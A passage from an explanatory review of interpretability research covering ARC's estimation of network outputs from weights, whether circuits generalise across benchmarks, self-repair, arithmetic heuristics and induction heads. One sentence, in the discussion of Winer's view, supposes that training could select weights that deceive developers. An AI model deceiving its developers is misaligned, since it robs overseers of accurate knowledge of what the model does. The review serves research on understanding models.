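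The method is particularly good at estimating low probabilities. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of a rare event. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, third-order propagation estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no such event, and when the probability is below about one in 5,700, sampling does worse than guessing zero.

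These calculations derive an average from weights, and they succeed where compact proofs fail because the algorithm can treat most of the small errors as random. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no circuits in the sense used in interpretability. The algorithm computes activation statistics from the weights, then the average from those statistics, without identifying any part of the network that does a particular job.

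### Deeper networks

Estimates get less accurate as layers are added. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K for L hidden layers of width n, so the ratio of depth to width would matter more than depth alone. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better methods. The contest still used random networks, and it allowed sampling as well as mechanistic estimation.

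The contest's first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. The best published entries used refined forms of sampling. The second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry based on third-order propagation that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Going from covariances to third-order cumulants cut the squared error by a factor of nearly 90. The final version also used constants fitted to eight public networks, so its estimates were not derived from the weights alone.

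The second-phase networks have a depth-to-width ratio of one to 64, the same as the four-layer networks in the original experiment, so the results fit the conjecture fairly well. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, has this ratio too. Its shape may therefore be less of a problem than its attention heads and trained weights.

### Trained networks

Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only low-order ones will miss them. So ARC has also studied very small trained networks directly. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and are trained to give the position of the second-largest.

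The smallest network has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC's researchers showed that its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. The decision is always right in four regions. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's dividing line slightly, so it gets the inputs in a thin sliver wrong. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

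The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Going through its regions one by one would take too long, so the researchers grouped them using approximate symmetries and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation, which rules out this approach for a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate.

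Here the researchers looked for features instead. They found a neuron that holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and others that compute similar maxima with one number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that scores 99%. But they had explained only five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and those only approximately. Most of the other eleven are densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC could not use this understanding to produce a competitive estimate of the 95.3%, and said that doing so would be a major breakthrough. The hand-built curve detector for InceptionV1 did not yield such an estimate either.

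An earlier ARC project studied small trained transformers. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the network's internals beat simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but the best black-box methods did better still. The team then moved to random MLPs, where it could make theoretical progress. ARC now compares its work to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. It still lacks the inductive step, a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

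### Real inputs and hidden structure

A method for trained language models would also have to handle real text. The results so far concern inputs with a simple mathematical description, such as Gaussian noise or four numbers chosen at random. Mike Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), points out that deduction can't reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than for relationship advice. He would let researchers use samples to learn about the inputs, but not about the network's behaviour. He draws this distinction because training selects weights that look good on the inputs it tests, and might even select weights that deceive the developers, whereas nothing has optimised the world's data in this way.

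The distinction is reasonable and easy to apply if the inputs follow a known type of distribution. For a bell curve, one can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the network's average output over that curve. Nobody has a comparable formula for the text that people send to a language model, and ARC has spent little time on the problem.

Winer also raises a more fundamental difficulty. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, the idea that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a program, so in the worst case its weights could be scrambled too, and analysing them would be hopeless. The matching sampling principle could still be true, because it requires only that a good explanation exists, but nobody could find that explanation by studying the finished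 network.

ARC proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. It hopes this would take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately obfuscate a network, so the worst case may never arise. If it did, the derivation would need the network's training history as well as its weights. The method for recording structure doesn't exist yet, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

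In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, assesses two assumptions behind the programme. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. His example of an unsolved case is GPT-5.6's success rate on randomly generated mathematics problems, which anyone can measure but nobody can predict by analysing how the model works.

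## Do circuits found on sample prompts cover a whole benchmark?

Most interpretability researchers look for the circuit that produces a trained language model's answers to a set of prompts. To explain a benchmark score with that circuit, they have to assume that it also operates on the questions they did not examine. The circuit must also differ from the mechanisms the model uses for everything else. Otherwise it can't explain why Google's Gemma 2 2B answers 82% of one set of science questions correctly and 57% of another.

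### Six tasks, two kinds of circuit

Li and Subramani tested both requirements on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. Two of their six tasks are ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, the two parts of the ARC science benchmark (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). The others are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary and John task, and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage.

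For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit of the network with a variant of attribution patching and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (between 234 and 1,188 per model) and once with individual neurons (at least 229,000 per model).

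Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over all the examples. Necessity compares two ablations on 200 fresh examples, one of the task's circuit and one of an equally large random set of other units:

necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. The table gives median reuse and the averages of the other two measures. EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and RelP changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the layers.

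| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The component-level circuits found with EAP-IG recur on most examples and matter a great deal. But ablating the circuit for addition hurts performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions does. The circuits overlap heavily, and in Llama 3.2 3B all six share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any computation inside it.

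Neuron-level circuits are much more specific, but they hardly recur from one example to the next. A few neurons score in the top tenth in half of the examples. That would almost never happen if the scores were pure noise, so these neurons are probably meaningful, and ablating them usually does a lot of damage. The other 96% of an example's circuit either varies from question to question or reflects errors in the scoring.

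Features learned by sparse autoencoders don't solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On the two ARC tasks, reuse was between 2% and 5%. Their results on the Mary and John task may explain why it can be so low. The model still got every name right when they switched off the 256 features that recur across examples, but the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000 when they switched off each example's own top tenth of features. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

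A component-level circuit can depend more on the researcher's method than on the task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks share 56% of their components, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task share 23%. The contrast between components and neurons is more robust, since it appears with both methods and when the researchers replace activations with averages instead of zeros. They did not test larger models or tasks that require multi-step reasoning.

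These results make it hard to fill in the accuracy formula, Σ f(S) · g(S), which requires the share of items on which each set of mechanisms succeeds. If nearly every item uses the same heads and MLP blocks, we can't tell from a list of those components which items the model gets right. But if nearly every item uses its own set of neurons, we have to estimate almost as many frequencies as there are items.

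### The same task in different words

Even a component that recurs may not do the same thing each time. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each Mary and John prompt the model answered correctly. Their method starts from one attention head attending to a particular token. It then finds which earlier components wrote the information that caused the head to attend there, and in which direction of the residual stream they wrote it. They call each such piece of information a signal.

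In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the prompt names the recipient first or second. One of the name-mover heads appears in both groups but receives different signals in each. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the recipient comes first, following that mark would select the wrong person, and the head uses more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a statistical test, so the details are tentative.

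In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small would have varied the order of the names and missed the effect of wording, which matters more in Pythia. Franco and colleagues also tested a multilingual model on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the prompts. The same components were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed.

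A faithfulness score can hide this kind of variety. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks in one data set. Half the prompts were addition problems, and the other half were entity-binding questions about what one box contains, given a list of which object is in which box. They then searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit containing 5% of the model's connections.

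| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. But it combined the two mechanisms, since 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who didn't know about the mixture could easily have taken this faithful circuit for a single mechanism.

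The same thing may happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for finding the answer. Using three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

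The seven pairs that failed in both directions are good evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way transfers are more ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap. Some tasks showed little variety. For example, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

The researchers then tried to sort examples by mechanism automatically. They scored how important each of the model's connections was for each example, then clustered examples with similar scores. For the seven pairs, this separated the variants well. All the Mary and John examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, although the researchers had set the number of clusters themselves. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.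 The method can therefore help find where mechanisms may differ, but it can't yet produce a reliable list of the mechanisms behind a benchmark.

### Multiple-choice benchmarks

Researchers ran into the same difficulty in an early attempt to explain benchmark answers in a large model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting, and chose six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. They investigated only how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is right. Even this step can be difficult. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when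 the researchers scored the text of the answers instead.

Lieberum and colleagues recovered most of the model's performance on these topics when they patched 45 of its about 5,200 heads and MLP blocks at once. The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. The researchers compressed the information these heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without harming performance, and suspected that this information represents an item's place in a list.

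If the circuit covers the whole benchmark, it should also work with other answer labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the heads apparently contributed nothing. The circuit explained the standard format well, but the researchers could not have used it to predict the score in another format, even with the same questions and answers.

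Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, avoid the problem of generalising by finding a new circuit for every question. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 386,713 connections between components. On single MMLU questions, the usual faithfulness score proved unstable. In one case, the model gave the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong one, while the circuit preferred the right option, yet the score was 2.15, more than twice the value for a perfect match. They therefore use

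score = 1 − |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|

where m is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, M is the model on the question, C is the circuit, and M′ is the model on a corrupted version of the question. They set negative scores to zero. Unlike the usual measure, this one penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

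With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, their circuits reached an average score of 0.6. A standard search needed about 200,000 connections to do as well. To find these small circuits, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, derived one circuit from each version, and kept the one that best matched the model on the original question. This shows that small, fairly faithful circuits exist for individual questions. But choosing the best circuit requires knowing how the model answered, so the method can't predict the answer. It also gives a different circuit for each question, so a list of circuits for all of MMLU would contain around 80 million entries, about 200 times the number of connections in the model. As an explanation of the model's MMLU score, such a list fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation be more concise than what it explains.

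### How much behaviour do features preserve?

Another strategy is to describe the whole network in terms of learned features before choosing any prompts. A complete description should preserve the network's average behaviour. To test this, researchers replace the network's activations with ones rebuilt from the features and measure how much the loss rises. Even a small rise matters, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Under the compute law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, 10% higher loss corresponds to training with about a seventh of the compute. A feature description that raised the loss by that much would be closer to an account of a much weaker model.

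The autoencoders that Li and Subramani used on Gemma 2 2B left between 6% and 53% of the variance in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. This reconstruction error does not translate directly into loss, because some errors affect the output more than others. In their ablation experiments, Li and Subramani added the missing part back, so the network normally gave exactly the same outputs as the original. They therefore did not measure how well the model would perform with the features alone.

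Anthropic's researchers tested this more directly in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They trained features to replace all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model and kept its attention layers. They tested the replacements only on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The largest replacement chose the same token as the original on 50% of these prompts, so it was wrong on the other half. It is a poor substitute for the model on this sample, though it would presumably do better on easier tokens.

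To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model's errors by adding "error nodes", which have no interpretation, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version matches the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. They then draw and prune an attribution graph, which shows how active features influence one another and the next token. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

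Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. In one successful case, the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is convincing evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

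Lindsey and colleagues' rough, subjective estimate is that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also did not explain why attention heads attend where they do, a gap Anthropic's researchers have since worked on.

Suppose researchers could fully explain how a model answers a quarter of a benchmark's questions, and the model got 80% of those right. Its overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 20% to 95%, because the researchers would know nothing about the other three quarters. They could narrow the range by assuming that the explained questions are typical, but then they would be estimating the score by sampling. That assumption would be doubtful, since questions with simple mechanisms are probably easier to explain and to answer.

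### What a benchmark-wide explanation would need

Explaining every question separately would be impractical and would not produce a concise explanation. Researchers would need to sort the questions into far fewer groups, each with its own mechanism, and show that each mechanism works on questions in its group that they had not examined. They would also need a rule for assigning new questions to groups without first running the model on them. Rai and colleagues describe assigning new examples as an open problem. With such a rule, researchers could count the questions in each group and combine these counts with each mechanism's success rate.

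The sample would also have to include the model's mistakes. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, Lieberum and colleagues chose Chinchilla's best topics, and Anthropic's test of its replacement model excluded wrong predictions. These choices are sensible for studying how a model does something well, but a benchmark score depends just as much on where the model fails. A circuit that reproduces the model's correct answers may not reproduce its errors, as the re-evaluation of the Mary and John circuit showed.

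Automation could reduce the labour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small transformers whose circuits were already known and asked them what each component does. The best agents chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of components and described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases. Stronger models have appeared since, but these circuits had only two components on average, compared with thousands of connections for a single MMLU question, and the agents did not have to find them. The better agents usually proposed reasonable hypotheses and failed when testing them, because their experiments were incomplete or their code did not run.

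## Can the effects of separate components be added up?

Even if researchers knew every mechanism in a model and what each one does on every kind of question, they would still need a rule for combining those effects to calculate the model's accuracy. The simplest rule is addition, which a transformer's architecture partly supports.

### What adds up and what does not

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each logit is a sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the logit of a token t as

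logit_t = (1/s) · Σ w_t · c_i

where c_i is the output of component i, w_t is the direction in the stream that raises token t, and s is a normalisation factor proportional to the length of the final stream vector. With s fixed, each component makes its own contribution to the logit, called its direct effect, and the direct effects add up exactly.

Researchers get the values of c_i for a single question by running the network, so adding them up reproduces the output they already have rather than deriving it. The sum becomes useful if someone can predict each component's contribution from the question alone.

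Even when components' effects on the logits add up, their effects on probability do not. Suppose a model gives the right answer and one wrong answer a probability of 50% each. A component that raises the right answer's logit by 1 increases its probability to 73%. A second such component increases it to 88%, and a third to 95%. The same contribution to the logit therefore adds 23, 15 or 7 percentage points, depending on what the other components have already contributed.

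Accuracy is even harder to derive from separate effects, because an answer counts as right however small its margin over the alternative. On a benchmark with two options per question, the components' average direct effects add up to the average margin between the right and wrong option (again with s fixed), but that average doesn't determine accuracy. A model with a margin of 1 on every question scores 100%, while a model with a margin of 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half has the same average margin but scores 50%.

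Finally, later components use the output of earlier ones, so a component also has indirect effects. Ablation measures both kinds together.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with the one it gave on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the logit of the model's top answer fell by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because ablation removes the direct effect and also deprives later components of the layer's output.

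When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a Chinchilla model, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Later MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but DeepMind had trained the Chinchilla model without it.

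An example with two redundant components shows why effects can't simply be added up when a network self-repairs. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and needs only one of two components, A or B, to stay that accurate. The table compares it with a network that needs both.

| Components removed | Accuracy if either is enough | Accuracy if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A | 90% | 10% |
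| B | 90% | 10% |
| A and B | 10% | 10% |

In the first network, removing either A or B alone does not lower performance, but removing both lowers it by 80 points. In the second, removing either component alone lowers performance by 80 points, so the separate effects add up to 160, but removing both lowers it by only 80.

On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small, with its backup heads, resembles the first network. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three main name movers together with eight backup heads (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026), the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

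An exact account of such effects exists, but it needs a term for every combination of components. For two components,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

In the first network above, the interaction accounts for all 80 points. For the eleven heads in GPT-2 small, the formula has 2,047 terms. Calculating them all would require ablating every combination of heads, including the combination whose effect the researcher wanted to predict.

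Gong and colleagues therefore measure only how much the effect of ablating a head grows once a given set of other heads is removed. By this measure, a backup head ranks above a head outside the backup group 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. But the researcher has to know the main heads in advance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The number of heads already removed also matters. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the backup response grew as researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another.

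### Is there a simple correction?

Researchers cannot correct for self-repair by assuming that later components always restore the same share of a loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models, using general text instead of one narrow task. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3. The repaired share differed between heads, and for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded 100%, so the model did better without the head.

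Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the normalisation factor s. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and scales up every remaining contribution, even if no other component changes its output.

More recent work suggests that the ablations themselves cause some of the disorder. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the answer. They fitted a straight line:

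E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values and −1 when they have the values for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At 0, they carry no information about which statement is true. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those. Suppose a neuron has an "own" term of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5. It contributes −1 in the intact model and +0.5 when the core signal is gone. An ablation study would record a repair of 1.5. The change occurs because the neuron's existing negative effect on the answer weakens with the core signal, not because a new mechanism switches on.

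Standard ablations correspond to a different λ for each pair of statements. This may explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

If the law held generally, researchers could calculate self-repair instead of measuring it afresh for every ablation. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted contributions at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The weights also partly predicted how the slopes ranked by size. But a straight-line response to one component does not guarantee that effects add. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that the interaction disappears if everything downstream responds linearly to all its inputs together. In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later neurons by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. The study that tested the law also covers only one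 main task, plus a smaller test on the Mary and John circuit, where seven of ten heads followed the law.

### A bag of heuristics

To predict a model's answer to a new question from its components, we need to know what each component will contribute. Researchers have come closest to this in arithmetic, where the only relevant inputs are two numbers and an operation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers.

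Most of these neurons follow a rough rule. One is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit or remainder, or to two identical operands. The rules can give the answer only in combination. If one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results with a 5 in the tens place, 158 is the only number that all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. An algorithm matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

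The rules causally affect the model's answers. Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The model can often answer correctly without one rule because several others support the same answer.

The researchers then tested whether the heuristics explain which problems the model gets wrong, using 50 problems it had solved and 50 it had not. The failed problems had more heuristic neurons on average, the opposite of what we would expect if errors came from a shortage of applicable rules. The summed contribution of these neurons to the right answer's logit was only slightly higher for the solved problems.

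One likely reason is that this sum leaves out the scores of the other answers. The right answer has to score higher than every other number, and a neuron that promotes results from 150 to 180 raises the scores of 30 wrong answers as much as that of the right one. A stronger test would add up the contributions to every candidate and predict that the model will choose the one with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues did not do this, so their account does not yield an accuracy figure. It explains how the model reaches its right answers much better than how often it reaches them. For example, Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, and a list of heuristics for each operation does not by itself explain the difference.

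### Faulty mechanisms in bracket matching

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing brackets. The models represent each of these endings as a single token. For each head and neuron, the researchers compared the direct effects on the four tokens to see which token it favoured most.

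Most of the accurate components were reliable for only one number of brackets, and many raised the logits of both right and wrong tokens. A few worked more generally, including one head in CodeLlama 7B that favoured the right token almost every time, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. The paper concluded that models fail at this task because faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones.

Such a failure can occur if, for example, a sound head adds 2 to the logit for four brackets while eight faulty components each add 0.3 to the logit for three. The faulty components add 2.4 in total, so the model predicts the wrong token. Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 raises its contribution to 3, which is enough to correct the prediction. The researchers ranked heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen using separate examples. They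 also tried this on ordinary arithmetic.

| Model and task | Heads strengthened | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, four brackets | 10 | 0% | about 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, multiplication | 30 | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 30 | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, addition | 30 | 0% | 0% |

A modest change can produce the jump from 0% to 100%. The prompts for four brackets differ only in a three-digit number, so their margins are probably similar, and nearly all of them can move across the threshold at once. Still, the intervention worked on new examples, which is good evidence that the sound heads were present but too weak.

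The researchers explained accuracies they had already measured but did not predict the new ones. They acknowledge assuming that contributions add up, and some of their results conflict with that assumption. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads raised accuracy to about 100%, but when they also strengthened five heads that matter for the task but act at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%. The method also failed on four brackets in GPT-2 Small, although its heads were about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium. Someone who knew only how reliable the heads were would have expected similar results from the two models.

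### Predicting errors from a model's internals

Errors can also arise when one component changes the input to another. In the Mary and John task, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would make the original circuit reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. In most of the newly reproduced errors, the additions altered the signal from the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then copied the wrong name. These errors depended partly on the object being given, a dependence that a list of each head's usual contribution would not show. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of 137 cases.

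The original circuit makes errors about as often as the model but mostly on different sentences, reproducing only 32 of the model's 225 errors. The extended circuit reproduces 169 of them but also makes about 276 others, so its error rate is nearly twice the model's. The extended circuit is therefore better than the original at predicting individual errors but worse at predicting the overall error rate.

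Other researchers predict errors without accounting for every component. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trains small classifiers on a model's activations. In the later layers, these classifiers detect whether the model's answer is wrong with 80% to 90% accuracy. One version decodes the model's answer and the correct answer separately and reports an error if they differ. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses known or partly known mechanisms to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. It covers five tasks, including MMLU, and also tests on prompts altered to make the model less accurate, for example by translation.

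These methods could help catch mistakes, but they require running at least part of the model on every question to get its activations. The second study also scores its predictions by how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. A perfect ranking is compatible with any error rate, because it doesn't show how many of the answers are right.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) comes closer to calculating an accuracy for problems of a new size. If a model solves one-digit problems 95% of the time, and a problem with two two-digit numbers requires at least four such steps, the model should solve at most about 0.95⁴, or 81%, of them. This assumes that the steps fail independently and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The 95% is measured, not derived from components. The researchers use the circuits to judge which problems the model solves in the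 same way, and therefore where they expect accuracy to fall predictably with length.

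## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

The best-known attempt to trace an aggregate behaviour to a single circuit concerns copying. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, most language models raise the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The attention heads responsible are called induction heads, and they also help to signal the repeated name in the Mary and John circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights.

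### How the circuit copies

Suppose a model has read the sequence A B ... A and has to predict the next token. The circuit works in three steps:

1. An early layer contains a previous-token head. At every position, this head attends to the token just before and adds a record of which token that was to the residual stream. The position of B now carries the mark "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A looks for a position with that mark. It finds B and attends to it.
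3. The induction head copies B to the output, which raises B's logit.

The second step uses the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this. As *What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out, no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean, so the circuit works even on random tokens. Researchers therefore find induction heads by showing the model a random sequence twice. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. This is the head's prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if it attends in this way and also raises the logit of the token it attends to.

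### The in-context learning score

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the model should answer "Cairo". The other is the general tendency of loss to fall as the context gets longer. Olsson and colleagues measured the second:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

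Averaged over many texts, the score in the trained models was about −0.4, meaning that loss was about 0.4 lower at position 500 than at position 50. The typical probability of the right token was therefore about 1.5 times as high at position 500.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. In models with more than one layer, the drop was below 0.15 nats at first, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump there. One-layer models developed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

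The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism too. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This is still a correlation. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In the "smeared key" models, each head could mix a token's key with that of the token before it:

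new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

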